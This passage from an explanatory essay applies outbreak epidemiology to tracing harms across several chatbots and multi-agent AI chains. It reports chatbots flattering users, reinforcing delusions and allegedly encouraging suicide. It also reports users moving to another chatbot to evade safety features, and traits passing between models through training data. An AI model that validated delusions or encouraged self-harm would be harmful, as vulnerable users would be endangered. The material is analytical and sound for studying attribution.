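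Once the food is off the market, *D* falls sharply. With *F* still at 40 and *D* down to 10, the threshold rises to 0.8. This is the best argument for the FDA's decision not to name the grower, which it still had not named by late November. The recall had removed the lettuce, and the company told reporters that it had dropped the grower. Chakraborty (2026), in *Cyclospora probe*, reports that the company will also stop processing iceberg lettuce from central Mexico for the US and Canada during the *Cyclospora* season.

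But *D* isn't zero, because a grower that loses one customer can sell to another, and next year's buyers don't know which farm had the parasite in its ditch. The FDA withheld much more than this from the other three *Cyclospora* summaries it released in November. In one of them, Beach found an outbreak involving an unnamed Mediterranean-style restaurant chain that made 66 people ill. According to the summary, investigators had linked the chain's restaurants in one area to *Cyclospora* for three years in a row.

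## When a person used several AI systems before a harm

Someone who talked to three chatbots in the month before a breakdown is in much the same position as the traveller who slept in three hotels. The conversations are parallel exposures, and the person's family may suspect one chatbot before anyone has looked at the other two. Investigators can try the methods they use to trace an outbreak to a hotel or a salad, but epidemiologists designed those methods for germs, and some of them work much less well on conversations.

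### How many people use more than one chatbot

In a February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults said they ever use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives figures for seven products from the same survey. The last column below divides each figure by 49%.

| Chatbot | Share of US adults | Share of chatbot users |
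|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 90% |
| Gemini | 24% | 49% |
| Copilot | 17% | 35% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 29% |
| Grok | 8% | 16% |
| Claude | 6% | 12% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 6% |

The middle column adds up to 116%, so the average chatbot user uses about 2.4 of these products. A very small group of enthusiasts who use everything couldn't produce that average, because too few people use Grok, Claude or Character.ai. Even if the overlap is as concentrated as the figures allow, about 19% of adults, or two in five chatbot users, must use at least two of the seven. The true share is probably higher. But someone who tried Gemini once last winter also counts as a user, so fewer people will have used two systems in the weeks before a harm.

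Commercial surveys are less reliable. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) reports that most people use several chatbots, but everyone in its sample had used one in the past week, and they seem to be keen on gadgets. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 60% of AI users turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57% to Gemini. If both figures refer to all AI users, at least 17% must shop with both. But only 49% of chatbot users told Pew they ever use Gemini for anything, so PYMNTS and Pew can't be measuring the same thing. In contrast, PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that most people first use conversational AI through a single dominant platform.

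### Cases with several systems

Few people are publicly known to have used several companies' chatbots before a serious harm. The clearest case emerged in December 2026 and concerns the teenager accused of killing five students and a teacher at a Canadian school that February. *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026) describes a court filing by OpenAI, which faces several lawsuits over the attack. According to the filing, in October 2025 the teenager told ChatGPT to gather everything it remembered about her, because she wanted to pass it on to a different model. OpenAI also claims that she used ChatGPT much less in the months before the shooting, and quotes her as telling ChatGPT that she was using Grok, a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, to "avoid OpenAI's safety features." SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

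OpenAI has an obvious interest in pointing to another chatbot. But it is quoting its own logs, and a judge has refused to keep them sealed, so outsiders should be able to check the quotations. The quotations are good evidence that she used Grok, but not of what Grok told her. The lawsuits also allege that OpenAI knew she was planning the attack and failed to warn the authorities, and her use of Grok does not rebut that allegation.

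A second chatbot can also help end a harm, so the last one a person used may not be the one that caused it. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) reports that a Mr Brooks came to believe, during long exchanges with ChatGPT, that he had made discoveries serious enough to report to the US National Security Agency. He says he kept asking ChatGPT for "reality checks" but that it reinforced the delusion. Eventually he put precise technical questions to a different AI model and set the two systems against each other, until ChatGPT responded that none of it was real.

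Other cases are harder to classify. *'Tell Everyone'* (Cole, 2026) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft by the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that the companies' chatbots goaded him into it. The two chatbots may not be separate exposures, because apps from different companies can share one base model. Michigan Public (2026) reports on an online support group for people who have had delusions after long chatbot conversations. Many of the group's stories involve ChatGPT, and some involve Gemini or Claude, but each member may have used only one chatbot.

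Lawsuits over delusions and suicides often name a single company. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents people harmed by technology, announced three suits in October 2026, all against OpenAI alone. According to the Pulitzer Center, the father of a Florida man who died by suicide sued Google, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into a delusional world. Plaintiffs have little reason to mention other companies' chatbots, so more people probably used several chatbots than the complaints suggest. Defendants have good reason to look for evidence of such use, as OpenAI did.

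### Offenders who switch between models

The use of several systems is better documented among people who misuse AI deliberately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly bans offenders who appear to use several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI also found that an operation Anthropic had exposed was run by an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. It could make the connection only because Anthropic had published the details.

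Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that a hacking group linked to China used Gemini and other AI tools to collect information on particular people, including targets in Pakistan. The group soon included similar targets in a campaign, though Google saw no attack that resulted directly from this research.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other messages mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own machines.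 OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online, none of which had attracted much engagement.

All these reports are limited to what one company can see on its own systems, as if each hotel in an outbreak had tested only its own taps. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated offenders may choose other providers for that reason. OpenAI could see that a group of phishers was researching what DeepSeek could automate for them, but not whether they then used DeepSeek.

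### What timing can tell us

Timing is good evidence of the source when an AI agent's action causes immediate harm. Suppose three coding agents have access to a company's customer database, and the database is deleted on a Thursday. An agent that last ran on Monday is unlikely to have deleted it, unless it scheduled the command in advance. In such cases, people's natural suspicion of the system used last is mostly justified.

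With delusions, the delay is much longer and nobody seems to have measured it, though legal complaints give some idea of how long plaintiffs believe it was. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT took weeks to convince him he was Jesus. In the suits announced by Tech Justice Law, the family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide describes conversations over three months, and two adults who say they developed psychosis describe "several months". Austin Gordon, whose case Cole covers in detail, started using ChatGPT in early 2023 and died by suicide in October 2025.

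These periods can't serve as an incubation distribution, because lawyers choose which cases to file and the periods in the complaints don't all begin at the same point. Gordon's first year of messages was mostly silly stories and questions about rhinoceroses, so counting from his first message would exaggerate the delay. The end point is also vague, because a delusion may be well established before anyone notices it, whereas a *Salmonella* patient can usually say when the cramps started.

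The timing formula can give almost any answer if the distribution of delays is unknown. Suppose someone used chatbot A for two months and then switched to chatbot B for the 30 days before a breakdown. Assume that both are equally risky per day and that no delay is longer than 90 days. If 80% of delays are shorter than 30 days, there is an 80% probability that B was the source. If only 20% are, the probability is 20%. OpenAI's point that the teenager had used ChatGPT much less in the months before the shooting has the same weakness. It is strong evidence if chatbots influence people within days, but weak evidence if the influence lasts for months.

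Unlike the visitors to the Dutch flower show, chatbot users rarely have just one exposure. The closest equivalent is probably the release of a new model, which exposes many people on a known date. Cole mentions a 48-year-old who had used ChatGPT for years and who, his wife alleges, suddenly became convinced that it was sentient a month after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. He died by suicide four months later. This is a single anecdote, and it became public because it fits the pattern. If researchers could collect hundreds of such cases, with the date each person began using the new model, they might get a rough distribution of the delays.

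### Comparing harmed and unharmed users

Suppose investigators ask 100 people who were harmed, and 100 similar people who were not, which AI systems they had used.

| | Harmed | Unharmed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used system A | 85 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1.4 |
| Used system B | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 3.9 |

The odds ratio for A is (85 × 20) / (15 × 80), or 1.4, and for B it is (30 × 90) / (70 × 10), or 3.9. The harmed people named A almost three times as often as B, so a reporter who interviewed only them would suspect A. But most unharmed people used A too, whereas harmed people used B much more often than unharmed people did. The 95% confidence interval for B's odds ratio runs from 1.8 to 8.4. For A it runs from 0.7 to 3.0, which includes 1, so the data are compatible with A being harmless.

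They are also compatible with A having harmed more people than B. Among unharmed people, users of A outnumbered non-users four to one. If A were harmless, the same ratio should hold among harmed people, so with 15 non-users we would expect about 60 users. There were 85, an excess of 25. The same calculation for B gives about 8 expected users and an excess of 22. So B looks more dangerous to each person who uses it, but A could still account for as many victims because far more people use it. A regulator deciding which system to inspect first would care about both the risk per user and the number of victims. Someone who used both systems and wants to know which of them did the harm would care mainly about the odds ratios.

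Real reports about ChatGPT resemble the first row of the table. By Pew's figures, about 90% of American chatbot users use ChatGPT, so if 90% of harmed users had used it, that alone would not be evidence that it is riskier than its competitors. Nor is OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Pulitzer Center puts this at 560,000 people out of 800 million and notes that OpenAI calls the estimate uncertain. People had psychosis and mania before chatbots existed, so without the same estimate for people who use other chatbots or none, nobody can tell how many of the 560,000 would have been ill anyway.

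Investigators would also have to be careful about where they find the harmed people. Tech Justice Law expects its three suits to join a group of California cases called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Everyone harmed in that group used ChatGPT because the cases are about ChatGPT, so comparing them with unharmed people would produce an enormous odds ratio even if ChatGPT hadn't caused the harm. EFSA's manual warns about this circularity. A fair study would start from hospital admissions or some other list that doesn't depend on which chatbot a person used.

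The unharmed users need to resemble the harmed ones in age, mental health and hours spent with chatbots. Matching them will be difficult because people's reasons for choosing a chatbot can be related to their risk. If users go to system B after A has refused them, as the teenager allegedly went to Grok, then B's users were already at higher risk before using it. Matching on age wouldn't correct for this, so investigators would have to ask users whether A had refused them, or check A's logs.

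Laboratory-style tests can help set each system's starting risk. 404 Media describes an experiment in which researchers took several models through the same long conversation with an increasingly delusional user. They measured the models' responses at the first message, after 50 turns, and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest. The experiment shows which models were more likely to agree with a delusional person, which is a good reason to give them a higher *r*ᵢ in the timing formula. Like swabbing kitchens in an outbreak, though, it can't show that any of them made somebody ill.

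### What matching chat logs can prove

Chat logs have one advantage over a frozen lettuce as evidence. They record exactly what the person and the chatbot wrote, and when, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on memory, as when patients are asked whether a meal had a garnish. If a patient believes that the number 1,089 controls the weather, the investigator can search three sets of logs for that number.

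But finding the belief in a chatbot's log is weaker evidence than finding a patient's strain of *Legionella* in a shower. A patient has to catch *Legionella* from somewhere, but people often form beliefs about the weather on their own, and this person may have typed the belief into the chatbot. A chatbot that agrees with everything will repeat the belief whether or not it was the source, so the match is almost no evidence that the belief came from the chatbot, just as a match to a strain found in every building would be almost no evidence against any one building.

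The match means much more if the chatbot was the first to bring up something unusual, so the order of the messages matters more than the match itself. A user would find it hard to arrive independently at an invented scientific paper or a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten, particularly if it appears in only one system's logs. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT led the 15-year-old "unprompted" into the conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The logs should show whether the word "unprompted" is accurate, but not whether he would have reached the same conclusion from a book.

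Without logs, matching is less precise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a program that criminals had written to get around two-factor authentication. The code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score for the flaw it exploited. Google concluded from these features, with high confidence, that an AI model had helped to write the program, and added that it did not believe the model was Gemini. The inference that a model was involved is reasonable, but these features don't show which one, because many models write tidy code with too many comments. Google is also clearing its own product, though it is in a better position than anyone else to check.

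A log can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who checked only which account was used would have suspected the company whose key was stolen.

### People in distress seek out chatbots

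Someone with early stomach cramps may eat only plain rice for two days. If an interviewer later asks what the patient ate before going to hospital, rice will be at the top of the list. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation, because the illness caused the exposure. To avoid being misled by it, investigators usually count only what the patient ate before the first symptoms.

The same thing can happen with chatbots, probably often. A person who is sleeping badly, has fallen out with friends and is starting to have strange ideas has the time and a motive to talk to a chatbot in the middle of the night. In the invented comparison, 30 of the 100 harmed people had used system B. Suppose that 20 of them started using it only after they had become ill. Then only 10 of the harmed people had used it beforehand, the same number as among the unharmed, and the odds ratio falls from 3.9 to 1, so the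 comparison no longer points to B.

Investigators need a date of onset that doesn't come from chatbot logs, such as the day a relative first noticed something odd or the person first missed work, but for many people no such date will exist.

Reverse causation doesn't rule out that a chatbot made things worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and was having delusions when he shared them with ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot deepened the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He doesn't claim that it caused his bipolar disorder. The harm to investigate is the suicide attempt, which came after the conversations, so it isn't enough to establish that he was ill beforehand.

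### Text that moves and models that change

When chatbot users copy text from one system into another, the first system can affect the second one's replies. The exposures are then linked, unlike those of hotel guests, who don't carry water from one hotel's shower to the next. If the teenager did give another model everything ChatGPT had stored about her, that model's replies depended partly on ChatGPT's records. Someone might also paste a theory that chatbot A helped to write into chatbot B, and B might call it brilliant. B's logs would show a chatbot endorsing a delusion, but an investigator would have to compare them with A's logs to find out where the text came from.

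An investigator also needs to record which model a person used and when, preferably with the length of the conversation, because one product can include very different models. On Valentine's Day 2024, Austin Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what would happen, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, after the release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI admitted was too flattering, the reply was "I love you too." The later chatbot could also draw on its memory of their earlier conversations, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a study that recorded only that Gordon "used ChatGPT" would treat the two as the same exposure. In the experiment that 404 Media describes, GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 among the safest. Someone could have used both under the name ChatGPT, and an odds ratio for "ChatGPT" would average them.

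Most users don't know which model they were talking to, and sometimes they may not be able to identify it from the app's name. WDEZ, a radio station, reports that Anthropic has accused two Chinese competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of secretly sending their customers' live conversations through Claude and using its responses as training data. If that is true, some of those customers may have been reading Claude's answers in another company's app.

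Companies also withdraw old models. Outsiders can then no longer test how the model responds to the same messages, just as outbreak investigators can't test a salad that the restaurant has thrown away. Plaintiffs may need a long time before they can face the evidence. The man who believed he was Jesus took six months to feel ready to look at his logs.

### Comparing people with themselves

The hardest part of the comparison method is finding unharmed people who resemble the harmed ones. The case-crossover design avoids this problem by using each patient as their own control. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced it in 1991 to study what triggers heart attacks. Investigators choose a short period just before the harm, called the hazard period, and one or more earlier control periods of the same length, then check whether the exposure was more common in the hazard period.

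Suppose 60 people had a sudden mental health crisis. Investigators find out whether each person spent more than two hours with a chatbot on the day before the crisis, and whether they also did so exactly one week before that day.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Only on the day before the crisis | 24 |
| Only a week earlier | 8 |
| On both days | 18 |
| On neither day | 10 |

The calculation is the same as for matched pairs, except that each pair is the same person on two different days. It leaves out the 28 people whose two days were alike, so the odds ratio is 24 / 8, or 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.7. If the patients used several chatbots, investigators can repeat the calculation for each chatbot.

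This design compares each person with themselves, so their age, genes, diagnosis and general liking for chatbots are practically the same on both days and can't explain the difference. Chat logs suit the design because they record exact times, so investigators don't have to ask people to remember what they were doing days earlier.

Anything that changes from week to week can still mislead investigators. A patient who stopped sleeping three days before the crisis would have had more hours to use the chatbot and a higher risk of breaking down, even if the chatbot had no effect. The crisis may also have caused the chatbot use, since it may already have been under way the day before it became obvious. And if people are generally using chatbots more each month, use will be higher on later days than on earlier ones. Investigators can measure that trend in people who stayed well and subtract it.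 Sleeplessness is harder to deal with, although many messages at four in the morning in a chat log are decent evidence of it.

The design also needs an exposure that comes and goes and a harm that starts abruptly. Investigators could use it to test whether one agent's activity tends to precede lost files, by comparing the hour before each loss with the same hour on other days. It would work poorly for a delusion that took three months to develop, because the control day a week earlier would fall in the middle of the exposure. The odds ratio could then be close to 1 even if the chatbot had caused the delusion entirely. For slow harms, investigators have to compare different people instead.

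### Shares that add up to more than 100%

A harm can have more than one cause, so there may be no single system that was the source. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which a harm happens when a set of conditions is complete. He called the complete set a sufficient cause and each member a component cause. People usually draw the set as a pie, with the components as slices. If any slice is missing, that pie can't cause the harm. Different pies can cause the same harm in different people, and one component may be a slice of several pies.

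Suppose that investigators somehow knew what had happened to each of 100 harmed people.

| What completed the pie | People |
|---|---|
| System A and severe lack of sleep | 40 |
| System A and system B | 35 |
| System B and an existing illness | 15 |
| Causes that involved neither system | 10 |

System A was a component in 75 of the 100 cases and System B in 50, which adds up to 125%. The total exceeds 100% because the 35 people in the second row count towards both systems, as they would not have been harmed if either system had been absent. Adding sleep and illness brings the total to 180%, and a more complete list of components would raise it further.

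The percentages measure how many people would have escaped harm without each component. Without A, 75 people would have escaped, without B, 50, and without either, 90. Some people are counted in both the 75 and the 50, so a company that shows its competitor's chatbot was a cause in 75% of cases has not shown that its own share is at most 25%. Adding the 25 and 22 excess victims from the earlier comparison of A and B could also count some people twice.

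For someone in the second row, the harm can't be divided into percentages caused by each chatbot, just as the illness can't be divided between the contaminated egg and the half-raw dessert. A court may still have to split the damages into shares that add up to 100%, but it is then deciding what is fair, because the causal facts don't determine the shares.

These sums hold only if nothing replaces a missing component, which is doubtful when users can easily switch to another chatbot. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign apparently happened anyway. According to OpenAI, the teenager in Canada went to Grok because ChatGPT had safeguards. If users switch like this, removing A prevents fewer than 75 cases, and improving one company's safeguards does less good than improving everyone's. Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from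 encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies at the same time, asking for better safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence.

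## When a fault passes through a chain of models

The three chatbots in the last section were parallel exposures. Many AI systems instead work in a chain, where a mistake near the start may only show several steps later, so people tend to blame the step where it appears.

### Three kinds of chain

The most familiar chain is an app that one company builds on another company's base model. Instructions, filters, databases and outside services may also sit between the user and the model. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the message as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. The employer receives a formal report, though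 the employee may only have had a bad afternoon. It would be hard to tell which component went wrong, and each company can usually see only the part it runs.

Two health apps from unrelated companies that use the same base model are like two restaurants with one supplier. Suppose both apps recommend the same wrong dose. An investigator who treats them as separate exposures will split the harmed users between them, and neither app may stand out. As in a traceback, finding that both lead back to a very popular model proves little. A better test is to give one app's instructions to a different base model, and then put the same question to the original model without the app. If the error occurs only with the original model, with or without the app, the model is the likely source. If it occurs only with the app's instructions, on either model, the app is the likely source. If it occurs only when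 the two are together, both contributed.

Agents can also delegate to other agents. A planner splits up a task, and other agents search, write or run code and hand over their results in ordinary language. One company may run the whole team, or each agent may come from a different company. Most research on finding the faulty link concerns teams like these.

A model can also inherit traits from another model whose outputs its developers used as training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. An investigator who read the training data would see only numbers and might wrongly rule out the first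 model as the source. Models with different base models can still copy ordinary mistakes from each other's text, so Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on Claude's answers would matter to an investigator even if Claude could not pass traits to their models through unrelated data such as numbers.

### The decisive error

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, at which step, caused a multi-agent task to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let *Z* be 1 if a run failed and 0 if it succeeded. For a mistake by agent *i* at step *t*:

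Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that mistake corrected) = 0, and otherwise Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0

A mistake is decisive (Δ = 1) if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the rule picks the earliest one, with the smallest *t*, as the decisive error.

Which agent is identified as the source of a failure depends on what counts as a correction. If investigators may replace a wrong final answer with the right one, the last agent counts as the source in every failed task, whichever agent caused the failure. The definition also allows them to adjust all the later steps "to ensure correctness", which, taken literally, would make almost any early mistake decisive. Rerunning the later steps after a correction is a stricter test, because the agents produce those steps themselves and may make new mistakes.

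In an invented example, a wholesaler uses four agents to restock a product. The planner delegates the job, and the research agent returns a demand figure from last year, with a note that it may be out of date. The writing agent puts the figure in a summary but leaves out the note. The executor reads the summary and orders far too much. Investigators rerun the task ten times unchanged, then ten times for each agent, with that agent's work corrected. They allow only corrections that the agent could have made with the information it had. The executor had no reason to doubt the figure, so its correction is limited to rechecking its arithmetic and the order form.

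| Correction | Successes in 10 reruns | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | |
| The research agent returns the current figure | 9 | 7 |
| The writer keeps the note | 6 | 4 |
| The executor rechecks its own work | 2 | 0 |

Blaming the last actor means blaming the executor, but correcting the executor made no difference. The earliest-error rule selects the research agent. Correcting that agent was also the most effective fix here, but the rule would have selected it even if correcting it had produced 6 successes and correcting the writer had produced 9. The writer mattered too, since keeping the note rescued four of the eight runs that would otherwise have failed.

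Investigators who ran each correction only once could easily have got this wrong. A single rerun with the executor corrected would succeed by luck one time in five, making the executor look decisive. Even ten reruns leave some doubt. If a correction made no difference, a gap as large as 9 successes against 2 would arise less than 1% of the time, but a gap as large as 6 against 2 would arise about 17% of the time. With twenty reruns of each and the same success rates (12 against 4), the 17% would fall to about 2%.

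Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a rival definition. For them the failure step is the first one after which failure is inevitable:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t* fails

By this definition, the research agent is not responsible for the wholesaler's order. Six of ten runs succeeded with the outdated figure still in place, so failure wasn't yet inevitable. It wasn't inevitable after the writer's summary either, because two of the ten runs that kept the summary succeeded. Only the order made failure inevitable, so the executor is responsible. This definition finds the last chance to stop the failure, rather than its origin as the first definition does.

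Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's job, so if one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent later misses it, they attribute the failure to the fact-checker. Under this principle, the writer would be at fault if the wholesaler had made it responsible for checking dates. So three reasonable people could read the same run and each name a different agent.

Researchers sometimes mix the definitions. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) trains and tests on data in the tradition of Zhang and colleagues, but describes the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes unrecoverable. *Failure as a Process* (2026) avoids the confusion by marking three separate points in each run. In one coding task, the agent made its decisive error at step 4, no recovery followed after step 7, and the first visible sign of failure came at step 14, ten steps after the error.

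The gap between the decisive step and the end of the run can be much longer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) took 47 failed coding runs, with a median length of 75 steps, and continued them from many points to see how the chance of success changed. The agent normally succeeded at these tasks between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so failure wasn't certain from the start. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and it was never the last step.

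### Making a rerun a fair test

A rerun with a corrected step can succeed because someone restarted the system, even if the correction had no effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares each correction with a control. It restores the system to the moment before the suspect step, inserts the correction and lets the agent continue, running this five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the correction. With only five runs of each kind, though, one lucky run moves the result by 20 percentage points.

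The wholesaler's investigators compared all their corrections with the same baseline, which may have understated the effect of the later ones. The baseline was an unaltered rerun from the beginning, which gives the research agent a second chance to find the current figure, but a rerun that starts with the executor doesn't. If that second chance explained both successes in the baseline, the executor's two successes would be a small improvement after all.

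Investigators have to restore an agent's environment as well as its log. Suppose the agent deletes a file at step 10, and investigators edit the log to remove the deletion. If the file is still missing, the agent will continue from a situation that could never have occurred. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that such a test measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect, investigators must go back to before the deletion and restore both the log and the environment. A software team can do this with a copy of its code, but nobody can do it with an email that a customer has already read.

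Some methods replace the rerun with a language model's prediction of whether a correction would have worked. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this for up to four suspect steps in each run. This takes much less computation than rerunning the system, but the prediction may be wrong.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the more basic objection that reruns estimate the value of altered systems instead of measuring contributions to the original run. This is a good reason to study the original messages to find out who wrote what. But the claim that the order would have been right without the writer's mistake is about an altered run, and reading the original messages can't fully replace trying that run.

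### Finding the error by reading the log

Often there is no working copy of the system to rerun, so someone has to read the execution log. Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark called Who&When to test how well this works. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, most of which a program had assembled to answer questions that required web research. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

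The team then gave the logs to GPT-4o. The model named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read a whole log at once. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, it named the right step 14.2% of the time. These figures come from different methods, although the paper's abstract attributes both to "the best method". The 14.2% is barely better than choosing a step at random, which would have scored about 11.6% on the same average. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

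Newer models do much better with equally simple instructions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones, and the right step in 51% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so small differences between models mean little. The team also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one of these models, a classifier picked the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. An investigator can use this technique only with access to a model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a competitor won't have.

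Better logs help as well. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs and recorded everything each agent received and produced. An AI program that could search these records identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%, compared with about 54% and 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Letting it also rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy slightly, to 33.3%. In the wholesaler's case, an investigator with only the outputs could see that the writer's summary lacked the note, but not whether the writer had dropped it or had never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures have this kind of problem.

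Where an error occurs in a run affects how easy it is to find. In Magentic-One, a system in which a central agent directs several specialists, most decisive errors came early. Chen and colleagues' program found 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan leaves little trace until something fails, whereas a late mistake often appears next to an error message.

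On some data, blaming the last step scores well largely because of how the failures were labelled. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, a customer-service agent had given up, and the labelling convention put the failure at the point where it gave up, which is near the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers report how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone, which would make many published scores easier to interpret.

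Long runs are harder still because symptoms can appear long after the error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. Half of the errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. In one, an agent planning a two-night trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for the whole stay. Later agents checked the budget repeatedly and even corrected a separate mistake about food and activities, but the hotel total stayed wrong. The best method tested found the exact step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible role in 51.1%. The role score is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks would have scored 40.3%.

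Much higher scores usually come from artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of the Who&When Pro benchmark inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. The advantage of this method is that the cause of each failure is known. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a program that found the exact step in 90.9% of the benchmark's text-based runs. When they trained and tested it on the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected, it scored 27.1%. The natural runs are more than four times as long, and an inserted error probably stands out from the text around it.

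Natural failures don't always have a single cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sets aside a group of runs that failed without any one decisive mistake. Successful runs can also contain mistakes, as 36.9% did in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Finding an error in a failed run is therefore a bit like learning that a *Salmonella* patient ate tortilla chips. The error becomes evidence only when investigators know how often it also occurs in successful runs.

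### Why the earliest error?

Whether correcting a step would have saved a run is a question of fact, although the answer may be a probability. Choosing the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run is a convention. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and say they follow the benchmark's protocol. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, justify the choice by the way failures cascade and by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. But Occam's razor is a reason to prefer one cause to five, and it doesn't favour an early cause over a late one.

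A better argument for blaming the first error is that many later mistakes only repeat it and disappear when it is corrected. *LongRCA Bench* applies this idea to handoffs with a clear rule. If an instruction already contained the error and the recipient merely carried it out, the instruction is the cause. The recipient is the cause only if it added an error of its own. This is close to the test for food chains, which is whether the hazard could already cause harm when it left the supplier. By this standard, the wholesaler's executor only passed the error along, but the writer added one by removing a warning.

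The best reason to look beyond the earliest error is that the most useful repair may be further along the chain. Correcting the research agent's figure fixes one order, but a writer that always keeps warnings would protect the wholesaler against any outdated figure that came with a warning, as thorough cooking protects diners against any contaminated egg.

Some researchers state in advance how they will assign blame. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changing business rules, separates the builder, who sets up a customer-service agent, from the agent. If the builder left out a rule that the case required, the benchmark attributes the whole failure to the builder, even if the agent also forgot to ask the customer for a crucial detail. Anyone who applies this convention will get the same answer, which is useful for comparing products, but the convention can't show which fault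 mattered more.

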